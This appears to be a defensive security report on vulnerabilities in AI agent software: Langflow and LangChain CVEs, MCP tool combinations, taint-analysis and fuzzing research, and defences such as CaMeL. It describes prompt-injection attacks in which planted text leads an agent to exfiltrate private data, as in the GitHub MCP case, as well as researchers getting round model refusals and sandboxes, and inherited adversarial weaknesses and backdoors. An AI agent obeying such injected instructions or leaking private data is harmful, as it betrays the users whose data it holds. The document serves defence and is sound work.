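A listing in the catalogue is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, particularly if the flaw, like CVE-2026-9198, gives strangers control of a server running default settings. If a flaw isn't listed, that is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 in September, yet The Hacker News found no Langflow addition to the catalogue after August.

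Duplicate numbering may partly explain this last case. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow <=1.2.x* places CVE-2026-0768 in Langflow's function for validating code, in versions up to 1.2.x. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes the earlier flaw in the endpoint of the same name, in every version before 1.3.0. The two may well be the same flaw. If so, a team that looked up only the newer number would not have found the flaw listed, though it had been in the catalogue since May 2025.

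Teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, updates the scores daily. EPSS scores only published CVEs, so teams had no score for CVE-2026-33017 when attackers first targeted Sysdig's decoys. NVD received the record on 20 March, more than 30 hours after that attack.

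An EPSS score, like a published severity score, is the same for a public Langflow server and an internal one. A low score may mean that few people run the software, so it is weak evidence that a server any scanner can find is safe.

Attacks may begin months after a flaw is published. The advisory for CVE-2026-33497, which lets an unauthenticated user read files from a Langflow server, appeared on 20 March 2026 with a working example. CrowdSec saw its first attack five months later, after somebody had added the flaw to a popular scanning tool in July. CrowdSec may have missed earlier attempts, because its detection rule only went live on 3 August. For most of those five months, nobody was known to have exploited the flaw. CrowdSec then recorded requests from 275 addresses in less than two weeks.

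Attacks on vulnerabilities in general do appear to be getting faster. Sysdig cites data from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Part of that fall may be an artefact if the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, because those from 2024 have had little time to be exploited late, which lowers the recent median. The figures also presumably leave out flaws that nobody has exploited. According to the security company Rapid7, quoted by The Hacker News, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell less sharply, from 8.5 days to five in a year.

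Sysdig puts the median time that organisations take to install a fix at about 20 days. Even a team that patches several times faster would be too late for an attack that starts within 20 hours. If strangers can reach a server, the lack of exploitation so far therefore gives almost no assurance in the first days after an advisory, and the operator should restrict access or switch the server off until the fix is in place. On a well-isolated internal network, an attacker has to get in first, so the lack of exploitation so far is a reasonable ground for waiting until the next scheduled upgrade. Operators can check which case applies before any advisory appears.

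An upgrade also doesn't undo an attack that already succeeded. One of the files that CVE-2026-33497 exposes contains the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who copied the key in August can make a valid administrator token for as long as the server accepts that key, even if a scanner reports that the server runs a fixed version. CrowdSec therefore advises operators to replace the key after upgrading.

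## LangChain: when the model's output carries the attack

The retailer could keep strangers away from a Langflow server by passing on only the text of customers' messages. This doesn't protect against CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in the LangChain framework, because the text alone may be enough for an attack.

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. Cyata, a security company, counted about 98 million LangChain downloads in one month in late 2025. The flaw is in langchain-core, the package that contains the framework's basic parts. Paganini (2025) writes in *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* that Yarden Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. The advisory appeared on 23 December.

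### From a customer's message to the flawed code

LangChain saves an object, such as a chat message with its settings, as plain data with a reserved key that marks it as an object for the loading function to rebuild. GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the LangChain project's advisory, explains that the saving functions did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key. The loading function then treated that data as one of LangChain's own objects.

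The loading function is more restricted than pickle, because it builds objects only from classes in a few trusted LangChain packages. But some of those objects make network calls or open files as soon as they are created. By default, the function would also fill in secrets, such as API keys, from environment variables.

In the retailer's assistant, an attack could take this path:

1. A customer's message goes into the prompt.
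2. The model writes a response that the message has influenced.
3. LangChain puts the response into a message object, which has fields for extra arguments and metadata as well as the visible answer.
4. LangChain saves the object, for example to keep the conversation history.
5. LangChain loads the saved data and builds whatever object it describes.

The advisory confirms the third step. It names the extra fields as the most common route and states that an attacker can control them through prompt injection. The attacker doesn't even have to be a customer. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the application later retrieves. (If the assistant has several tools, that material can include another tool's output.)

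Only the retailer's own software writes to the conversation history, but this is no evidence that an outsider can't influence what is in it, because the software stores whatever the model returned. With the PyTorch model file, similar control over storage was good evidence that an outsider couldn't influence the input. A hash of the saved conversation history would also match even if the model's output contained an attack.

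Two details still need checking in each deployment. The first is whether any code turns the model's output into structured data, because writing the reserved key in a sentence doesn't trigger the flaw. The advisory doesn't list which model provider integrations do this. The second is whether the attacker can get a secret out once LangChain has loaded it into memory, perhaps through a class that makes a network call or an application that displays the loaded data.

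### Which applications use the affected functions

The flaw affects langchain-core versions before 0.3.81 and from 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. The advisory lists 12 uses that make an application vulnerable. The table shows some of them, along with two uses that are safe from this flaw.

| What the application does | Vulnerable? | Who could supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Streams events with `astream_events`, version 1 | Yes | Anyone who can influence the model's response |
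| Streams events with `astream_events`, version 2 | No | Not relevant |
| Streams logs with `astream_log` | Yes | Anyone who can influence the model's response |
| Keeps conversations with `RunnableWithMessageHistory` | Yes | Anyone who can influence an earlier message or response |
| Loads saved responses from a langchain-community cache | Yes, if the responses are untrusted | Anyone who can influence a cached response |
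| Loads a shared component from LangChain Hub | Yes, if the component is untrusted | The component's publisher |
| Shows the model's text and never saves or loads LangChain objects | No | Not relevant |

The first two rows look the same in a call graph because both applications call the same function, and only the value of one argument differs. An analyst can usually find that value in the source code, unless the program loads it from a configuration file.

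Searching the application's own code for the saving and loading functions isn't enough either, because features such as LangChain's message history call them internally.

A supplier that streams only version 2 events and has ruled out the other uses could truthfully state that the vulnerable code is not in the execution path. That statement would become false if a developer started using LangChain's message history with an affected version.

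The fixed versions escape the reserved key and make the loading function stricter. By default, the function now accepts only a limited set of classes, does not read environment variables, and blocks a type of template that can run code. Developers can reverse each of these defaults if an older application requires it.

LangChain's JavaScript packages had a similar flaw, and a separate OSV record, *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), lists the affected versions. A company that uses LangChain in both a Python server and a JavaScript application therefore has to check both records.

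### Why taint analysis stops at the model

Taint analysis looks for a path from a source, where attacker-influenced data enters a program, to a sink, an operation that could do harm with that data. For every function on the path, the analysis needs a rule for how the output depends on the input, which it can usually derive from the function's code.

In the retailer's assistant, a tool can read the code that assembles the prompt and the code that saves and loads the response. A call to the model sits between them. The model's weights determine the response, but nobody can derive a rule from them that predicts which text the model will return.

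Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that an analyst can assume the model passes on everything in its input, which produces false alarms, or nothing, which misses attacks. The widely used tools CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat a model's response as a source of untrusted data, so they miss any attack that runs through the model. Assuming that everything passes through did poorly in the team's tests, with an F1 score of 47.5%.

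PRISM selects the routes a taint analysis should follow by classifying what happens to each piece of text that a program inserts into a prompt. The model may copy the text, paraphrase it, summarise it, reduce it to a score or leave no trace of it. PRISM also records whether the output is prose, structured data or something executable, because a command in a sentence is harmless if no program will run it. It uses 25 labels developed from 8,119 examples. With these labels, the taint analysis reached an F1 score of 81.7%, against 62.8% for the best alternative. On six CVEs in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, PRISM flagged every vulnerable version and cleared every fixed one.

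PRISM is less suited to proving that an attack can't happen. Its labels are based on examples produced by running prompts with plausible values inferred from each program's code, but an attacker will choose implausible ones. If the retailer's model normally ignores the delivery note on an order, PRISM could label the note as absent from the output and drop that route, yet the model might not ignore a note that contained instructions. Xu and colleagues claim only that their method is sound relative to its labels, so a wrong label can hide a real route.

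### Generated code and generated queries

Applications that run model output as code have the same problem in a simpler form. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, gives the example of a website that solves users' maths problems by having a model write a program for each one and then running that program. A user who can make the model write a different program can run code on the server. CVE-2023-39662 is a flaw of this kind in version 0.7.13 of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data.

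CVE-2024-8309, in LangChain 0.2.5, concerns database queries that a model generates. The harm depends largely on what the application's database account is allowed to do. If the retailer's assistant wrote its own queries, an attacker would gain little through an account that could only read the product catalogue, but could do serious damage through one that could change orders.

These flaws are harder to fix than CVE-2025-68664. LangChain was never meant to build objects from a customer's data, so escaping the data removes no intended feature. The maths website is meant to run generated code, so its developers have to limit what that code can do.

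The published categories don't show which flaws an attacker can exploit through a model. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) dominate the advisories for language-model software. All three are much older than language models. GitHub classifies the LangChain flaw, CVE-2025-68664, as unsafe deserialization. The standard catalogue of weaknesses also has an entry for failing to validate generative AI output, but a team that searched its alerts for that entry would miss the LangChain flaw.

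The vulnerable code can also be in an inference server rather than an agent or a framework. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which assembles a dataset of 116 flaws, cites a vLLM advisory about remote code execution in the parser for Qwen3-Coder's tool calls. Because that parser processes the model's output, an operator who considers only the requests entering the server would overlook this route.

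### Research tools that follow the path

Researchers have built several tools to find ways an attack can pass through a model. LLMSmith, which Tong Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, searches a program for chains of calls that lead from its public functions to a few dangerous ones. It then tries prepared prompts on the running application. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises what appears to be an early version of the LLMSmith study, which found 13 flaws in six frameworks and vulnerabilities in 17 of the 51 applications tested.

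Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later ran LLMSmith's static analysis on 20 popular open-source agents for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* and found it too crude. Only ten of its 342 reports were real. In many of the false ones, users couldn't control the data, or LLMSmith had linked unrelated functions because their names matched.

Their own tool, AgentFuzz, needs no rule about the model because it observes what the model does. It first finds the sensitive operations in an agent's code and the functions that lead to them. A language model uses the names of those functions to write a request that should make the agent choose the right tool. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent and records which functions run. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewords the request. If a condition in the code blocked the data, it works out a value that satisfies the condition. Finally, it inserts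 a harmless test value and checks whether that value reaches the sensitive operation.

AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the 20 agents. The team then replaced the harmless values with harmful ones and exploited all 34. In 14 cases they first had to get round the model's refusals or the developers' instructions to it, so a flaw could be exploitable even if the model refused at first. In five cases they had to escape a restricted environment for running code.

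*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an application without running it. It treats a model's response as attacker-controlled if users can influence the prompt, and traces where that response reaches any of 236 sensitive functions. A language model then reviews each route and discards those where the prompt is fixed or the program checks the output properly.

| Tool | Runs the application? | Tested on | Confirmed findings |
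|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Yes, after a static search | 11 frameworks and 50 applications | 13 flaws in six frameworks and 17 vulnerable applications, in the early version |
| AgentFuzz | Yes | 20 agents | 34 flaws, all exploited by the researchers |
| TaintP2X | No | 4,772 code repositories | 7 flaws, confirmed by developers |

He and colleagues also compared the tools on 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz seven. The gap is mostly due to what each tool can analyse. AgentFuzz couldn't handle 23 of the cases, many of them in frameworks such as LangChain. LLMSmith was built for code injection, and it found 17 of the 22 flaws of that type, while TaintP2X found 18. Both found the LlamaIndex flaw. TaintP2X missed the LangChain query flaw, and LLMSmith doesn't cover query flaws like it.

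TaintP2X reported 101 routes in 75 of the 4,772 repositories. In two of them, the model's output went into an e-mail, as it does in the retailer's assistant. The team sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven. The other 33 may still be correct, since developers may not have replied, but nobody has shown them to be exploitable. A separate breakdown of the full system's results lists 78 real routes and 36 false ones. These total 114 rather than 101, but they suggest that roughly a third of the reports are false alarms.

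Some of the false alarms arose because a run-time check blocked the route, but such checks can fail. He et al. examined an add-on for ComfyUI, a visual tool for building AI workflows. The add-on compares generated code with a list of forbidden functions before running it. The list was incomplete, and the researchers got the model to write code that passed the check and created a file on the server.

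### What a failed attack proves

A failed test attack shows only that certain prompts didn't work on one model in the time allowed. AgentFuzz spent five minutes on each sensitive operation and ran every agent on GPT-4o with randomness set to the minimum.

Liu and colleagues checked how much AgentFuzz misses by reading the code around 83 operations that it had not flagged. In 78 cases users couldn't control the data, and in four a strict check made the data safe. Both are good reasons to call an operation safe, but the researchers found them by reading the code, not from AgentFuzz's failed attacks.

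The remaining case was a real flaw in an agent called Devika, which stores text from one message and uses it dangerously in a later one. AgentFuzz missed this flaw because it tests for attacks that work with a single prompt, and it could miss an attack through LangChain's message history for the same reason. If the sample is typical, about ten of the 794 unflagged operations are vulnerable, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

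A test also covers only the harms it checks for, so an agent can pass a test for code execution and still be easy to shut down. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a later study that also tested 20 agents, searched for flaws that let a request exhaust an agent's resources and found 36 of them across 16 agents.

### Relying on a better-behaved model

Many developers expect the model to refuse dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues cite TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent that instructs its model to reject anything with a potential security risk. Some argue that if models become much better at refusing, attackers will no longer be able to exploit the vulnerability through them.

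A better-behaved model does make attacks less likely to succeed, which is useful while a company waits to install a fix. But the route is still there. Suppose a new model lowers the success rate of an attack from 1% to 0.01% per attempt. For the same overall chance of success, an attacker then needs about 10,000 independent attempts instead of 100. That may deter someone typing by hand, but perhaps not someone with a script, unless the retailer limits the number of messages. (Measuring such a low rate is also difficult.)

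The model may not recognise the attack either. Exploiting the LangChain flaw takes only a small piece of structured data in the response, which may well look harmless to a model trained to refuse plainly dangerous commands, such as deleting every file on a server.

The model may also change, because the retailer switches to a cheaper one or the supplier of a hosted model updates it. The earlier tests of the model's behaviour then no longer apply, but no scanner raises an alert, because the version of langchain-core hasn't changed.

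Changes to the code can remove edges from the graph that a taint analysis produces, but better behaviour by the model can't. Upgrading langchain-core stops the loading function from treating a customer's data as an object. The retailer could also have its program accept only "refund" or "replacement" from the model and discard the rest of the response, including the extra fields, before saving anything. An analyst could then tell from that rule what can get through, whatever the model writes.

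If the assistant uses LangChain's message history and the retailer has made none of these changes, a VEX statement that an adversary cannot control the vulnerable code would be unjustified. The safer status is "affected", with a recommendation to upgrade, even if every test attack has failed.

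## MCP tools that become exploitable in combination

Applications that give a model tools let its output trigger actions by design, whereas the LangChain flaw let output trigger actions that the framework's developers never intended. Many applications provide these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, because the model can pass whatever it reads with one tool to the other.

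### Who chooses the arguments

An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as reading files or searching a database. The application gets each server's list of tools and gives the model their names, descriptions and required arguments. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments. The application then sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model, which may call another tool.

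The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled". The user sets the task, but the model fills in arguments such as the folder, search term or recipient. An attacker may be able to influence those arguments through indirect prompt injection, so the specification requires servers to validate every input.

The model also carries data from one tool to the next. Since July 2026, MCP has had no session to store data between calls. A shopping-basket tool, for example, returns an identifier that the model has to repeat when it adds an item. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that this works better than hidden session data. Because the model passes the identifier, no line of code connects the two calls, so a call graph of the servers will not show the connection.

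### What the Git server's flaws allowed

Git records the history of the files in a folder, called a repository. Anthropic's reference Git server, mcp-server-git, lets a model run Git commands. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the server. The CVE records appeared on 17 December 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings in January.

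| Flaw | What the server failed to check | What the flaw allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the model created a repository | Turning any folder the server could access into a repository, which opened its files to the other Git tools | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Text that the server passed to Git commands | Overwriting files | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether a call stayed inside the repository the user had chosen | Working on any other repository the server could access | 2025.12.18 |

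(For the second flaw, MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025) gives the fixed version as 2025.12.17, but tells users to install it "when it is released". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) gives 2025.12.18, which is the safer version to require.)

An attacker only had to put text where the model would read it, such as in a project's README file, and didn't need access to the user's computer. With the Git server alone, the attacker could destroy files or make the model read private ones. Cyata notes that the server gave the attacker no direct way to retrieve what the model read.

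To run code, the attacker also needed a tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings. The Git server could create a repository in a new place but couldn't write those settings. A model that also had the filesystem server could use it to write them, then use the Git server to make Git act on them, which the filesystem server couldn't do by itself.

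Cyata's claim that the flaws work on any configuration is fair for reading and destroying files, but code execution required the second tool. That requirement probably protected few people, because most set-ups at the time had either the filesystem server or a code editor that let the model write files.

The combination may have affected how seriously Anthropic took the reports. Cyata reported the missing folder checks in June 2025, and the report was closed as "informative" a day later. Anthropic reopened it after Cyata sent a second report in July that showed code execution, although the second report also described the file-overwriting flaw.

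The severity score for the first flaw reflects the same difficulty. MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) rates the harm to the Git server itself as "none" and the harm to other systems as "high", with an overall score of 6.5 out of 10. A team has to look at the other tools in its application to learn what "other systems" means there.

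Upgrading fixes the three flaws, but Cyata also advises users to check which servers run together. That advice still makes sense after the upgrade, because combining a tool that can change a repository's settings with one that makes Git act on them is presumably risky even if neither has a bug.

### A flaw that depends on the server at the other end

CVE-2025-6514 is in mcp-remote, a program that connects applications to MCP servers on other machines. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a malicious server can send a crafted login address during connection setup. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 pass this address unsafely to the operating system, which lets the server's owner run commands on the user's machine if it runs Windows. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, and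 version 0.1.16 fixes it.

This attack happens before the model calls any tool, so the model plays no part in it. The risk depends on who runs the server and who can tamper with the connection. A developer who uses mcp-remote to try out a stranger's server is at risk, but a colleague who uses the same version only to reach the company's own server over an encrypted connection is safe unless somebody takes over that server. If the connection is unencrypted, someone on the same local network can also impersonate a trusted server. JFrog considers this likely because people tend to trust servers on their own network.

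An analyst assessing this flaw therefore needs the application's list of server addresses rather than its list of tools, and has to find out whether users can add addresses. MITRE (2025) includes the untrusted server in its description of the flaw, but a scanner that compares versions will raise the same alert for both developers.

### An attack with no bug to fix

The MCP server for GitHub, a platform where developers store code, lets a model work with a user's public and private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs set up an account with both kinds and posted a hostile bug report in the public repository, as any stranger could. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports, the model read the hostile one, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The data included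 the names of private projects and the user's salary.

Every tool worked as its developers intended. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration used no bug in the server, which had access to the private repositories through the user's own account. There was therefore no flawed version to list in an advisory, and Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem by changing the server alone.

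In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind the attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. A single server provided all three, so reviewers who checked only which servers run together would have missed the combination. Reviewers have to check individual tools and what the user's account allows each one to do.

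### Drawing the agent as a graph

An analyst can look for such combinations by drawing the agent as a graph whose points are data sources, tools, the model, and the people or systems outside the company. An arrow runs from one point to another if data can flow that way, and permissions determine which arrows exist. For example, no arrow runs from a private repository to a tool that can read only public ones.

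The model receives every tool's results and can write any tool's arguments, so the analyst should assume that data from any tool can reach any other tool unless something restricts that flow. This assumption will cause some false alarms.

Stealing data then requires one path that carries the attacker's text to the model and another that carries private data from its source to the attacker.

Suppose the furniture retailer builds an assistant for its support staff. One tool opens the customer message an employee is working on, another looks up any order, and a third writes notes that only staff can see. A hostile message could make the model look up another customer's order, but the details would stay inside the company.

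Employees then ask for a way to check whether a courier has delivered a parcel, and a developer adds a tool that opens web pages.

| Tool | Brings in strangers' text | Reads private data | Can send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message reader | Yes | Only the sender's own | No |
| Order lookup | No | Yes | No |
| Staff notes | No | No | No |
| Web-page reader (new) | Yes | No | Yes |

To open a page, the new tool sends the page's address to the website, and the model writes that address. A hostile message could now make the model look up another customer's order and put the details in an address on the attacker's website. A reviewer who looked only at the new tool could miss this, because the tool opens public pages, changes nothing and holds no passwords. The older tools haven't changed, and a review of any one of them would still find nothing wrong.

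Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The table's three questions require only 30 answers for ten tools, and the dangerous combinations follow from those answers. But this method finds only the harms somebody thought to ask about. The table's three columns would not have revealed the Git server's code execution, because detecting it requires columns for writing files and for running commands found in them.

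### What a "not affected" statement has to name

Even if the web-page reader has no known flaw, its maker could not say that an application containing it is safe, because the maker doesn't know what the other tools can read. A supplier that ships an application with a fixed set of tools can assess them together. If customers can add their own servers, only the customers know the final combination.

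Suppose a supplier uses an old version of the Git server and claims that an attacker cannot use CVE-2025-68143 to run code, because no other tool can write files. The claim does not hold for a customer who has added the filesystem server, which can write files. A "not affected" statement that relies on the absence of a tool should therefore list the tools the supplier assessed, with their versions and permissions. The standard VEX justifications are fixed labels, so this list has to go in the free text.

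The list of assessed tools can go out of date even if nobody installs anything. MCP allows a server to change its tools while running and to notify applications that have asked for such notices. An application could compare the current list with the assessed one and refuse any tool that wasn't assessed. That would catch a new tool but not an old one that now behaves differently under the same name. Under the specification, applications are not to trust a server's description of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. A supplier can't check a remote server's behaviour once and rely on the result, because the server's operator can change the program at any time.

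### Removing the path

The most direct defence is to narrow what a tool can do. The retailer could replace the web-page reader with a tool that takes an order number, finds the tracking number in the retailer's database and contacts only the courier. The model could no longer choose the address, so no message could direct it to the attacker's website. However, employees couldn't open other pages. In the GitHub case, a user could give the server access to only the public repository.

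Another approach lets the agent keep all its tools but limits which ones it can use together. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, so an agent that has read a bug report in the public repository can't then open a private one. The rule would stop the demonstrated attack, but it covers only repositories. If an agent works in a private repository and also reads strangers' web pages, all three parts of Willison's trifecta can still be present. The rule also prevents legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

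CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and information about the tools. It writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results where the planning model can't see them.
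3. If the program needs something from a piece of text, such as an order number, a second model with no access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

If an employee of the retailer asks whether a customer's parcel is late, the program might read the customer's message, extract the order number, look up the order and open the courier's page. A hostile message can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still supply another customer's order number. The policy has to guard against that, for example by blocking order details from being put in a web address unless the website's owner is allowed to read them.

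This makes part of reachability analysis possible again. The plan is ordinary code, so an analyst can see every tool call it allows, regardless of what the second model returns. But the planning model writes a new plan for each request, so an analyst who wants to approve the system in advance has to rely on the policies.

### Protection and lost tasks

Researchers usually test such defences by planting hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, then counting how often the attack succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises early results in which CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common test set, with comparable task performance. Later studies found similar protection but a larger drop in task performance.

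*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using attacks that another model rewrote over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated cases.

| Study and defence | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with defence | Effect on ordinary tasks |
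|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues: CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer completed |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues: CaMeL extended across agents | 12.9% | 0.0% | About 25 points fewer completed |
| Ma, Li and colleagues: Progent, which restricts tool calls to fit the request | 52.4% | 7.7% | At most 7 points fewer completed |
| Ma, Li and colleagues: PIGuard, a filter for hostile text | 52.4% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half fewer completed |
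| *The Devil is in the Context*: CaMeL | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% completed |
| *The Devil is in the Context*: PromptArmor, a filter | 17.5% | 7.5% | 90% completed |

The rows are not directly comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured lost tasks and attacks on different test sets. The attack figures from Ma, Li and colleagues are for one older model, GPT-4o-mini, while their task figures cover several models. The percentages in *The Devil is in the Context* are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. CaMeL's lead over PromptArmor there may therefore be a difference of two attacks.

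Even so, it is fairly clear that attackers can evade filters more easily than restrictions. The filter PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks that Ma, Li and colleagues tried, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. A filter has to recognise hostile text, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Progent limits what the agent can do, so rewording helps much less. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall but lost the most tasks on four of the five models. ROPE, which tracks where data comes from, also lost at most 7 points, but Ma, Li and colleagues developed it, so its result needs independent confirmation.

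The fixed attack also succeeded more often when the user's request was open-ended. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as working through a to-do list on a web page. In the two categories of more specific requests, it succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases. Open-ended requests are also difficult for CaMeL, because the planning model can't write down the tool calls before the document has been read.

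The penalty from using CaMeL seems to shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it was 13.4 points rather than 21.6. But on this test, those models were also the least vulnerable without CaMeL. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, and 1.5% of those on Fable 5 did. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on a strong model alone, because the test's attacks don't adapt to the model. They cite a large trial in which adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model. A company whose agent handles valuable data would use CaMeL to protect against adaptive attacks, and this test doesn't measure how much protection it gives against them.

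*ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing defence, found that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters because it has to write a program, run it and sometimes rewrite it after an error.

### Secure agents that are insecure together

The combination problem also arises when a company connects several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted a hostile instruction in the database.

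The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed their plans. The coordinating agent's program then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planning model read the hostile instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, that individual protection can't guarantee the plan of any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted data source. Their extension sends instructions and data separately, so that a planning model never sees data that came from a tool. It stopped all the attacks in their test but lowered task completion by about three more points.

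None of the tests used data-flow policies. The results therefore show that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they don't show how well CaMeL stops an attacker from changing the data in a permitted step, or how many tasks a strict policy would prevent it from completing.

### Asking a person to approve each call

Many applications ask the user to approve tool calls. The MCP specification recommends that a person see a call's arguments before it runs and always be able to refuse it, but it doesn't require either.

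Approval can work if the person sees the harmful tool call and understands it. In the GitHub demonstration, the user had asked for the bug reports to be read, and opening another of the user's repositories might have seemed reasonable. The user's best chance to stop the attack was at the last call, which published the private data, provided the application showed the full text and the user read it. In the retailer's case, an employee would have to notice a customer's details inside a long web address.

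There is little evidence on how people use approval prompts. At the time of the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company gives no figures and sells an automated alternative, though its claim is plausible for users who have to approve dozens of harmless calls a day. Approval would not have stopped an attack through the flaw in mcp-remote, which needs no tool call.

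An application can make approval more useful by asking only before calls that send data outside or change something important, and by not offering "Always Allow" for those calls. That lowers the risk, but a supplier still shouldn't give approval as the reason for a "not affected" statement. CISA accepts a built-in mitigation only if it completely prevents known attacks and users can't turn it off. Approval doesn't meet these conditions, because a tired employee can approve an attack with one click and "Always Allow" lets users turn the prompts off.

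## Pretrained weights whose weaknesses survive fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a public model before they connect it to tools. The fine-tuned file differs from the one in which researchers found a weakness, but the weakness may still be there. In several recent studies, attacks that worked on a public model often still worked on models derived from it.

A derived model can inherit an unintended sensitivity to adversarial inputs, which are images or texts that an attacker has adjusted until the model makes a mistake. It can also inherit a backdoor, which is a weakness that someone planted deliberately. Both come from the values of the weights, so a safer file format doesn't remove either one.

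### Attacking a model through its public ancestor

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input moves the model towards a wrong answer, and keep making changes until the model gives one. A company can make this much harder by keeping its fine-tuned weights secret. But if it started from a public model, an attacker can download that model, optimise the input on it, and send the result to the company's system. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

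It is easiest to see why this works with a frozen encoder. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes what the picture shows. Developers often leave a public encoder exactly as it is and train only a few new layers that use its embeddings. Call the encoder $f$ and the new layers $g$, so that the system's answer for a picture $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of an intact chair to get a picture $x'$ with the same embedding as a photograph $y$ of a broken one. Then

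$$f(x') = f(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(x')) = g(f(y))$$

whatever $g$ is. The developer's own training can't help, because the two pictures are already identical when they get to the new layers. In practice the embeddings match only approximately, so the attack sometimes fails.

If the developer fine-tunes the encoder as well, it matches the pretrained original less closely. But fine-tuning usually adjusts the encoder's learned features, such as textures and shapes, rather than replacing them. Encoders that different organisations trained separately can also have similar features, because they learned from similar pictures with similar objectives. An attack can therefore carry over even between models that don't share pretrained weights.

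### One pattern against many image encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) measured how well such attacks transfer between versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions. Many systems that answer questions about images contain a CLIP encoder. The team optimised a single faint pattern on up to 64 public encoders and then tested it on nine others. An attacker can add this pattern to any picture, and it changes no colour value by more than 12 steps out of 255.

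The success rate is the share of a model's normal performance that is lost. For example, at a rate of 75%, an encoder that usually classifies 80% of pictures correctly would get only 20% right. Averaged over eight collections of pictures, the pattern from the pool of 64 encoders had a success rate of 75.6%, and one from a pool of 16 had a rate of 69.2%. The best earlier method reached 51.6%, and the new method with a single encoder reached 48.4%.

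The team also tried the pattern on four larger models that describe pictures and answer questions about them.

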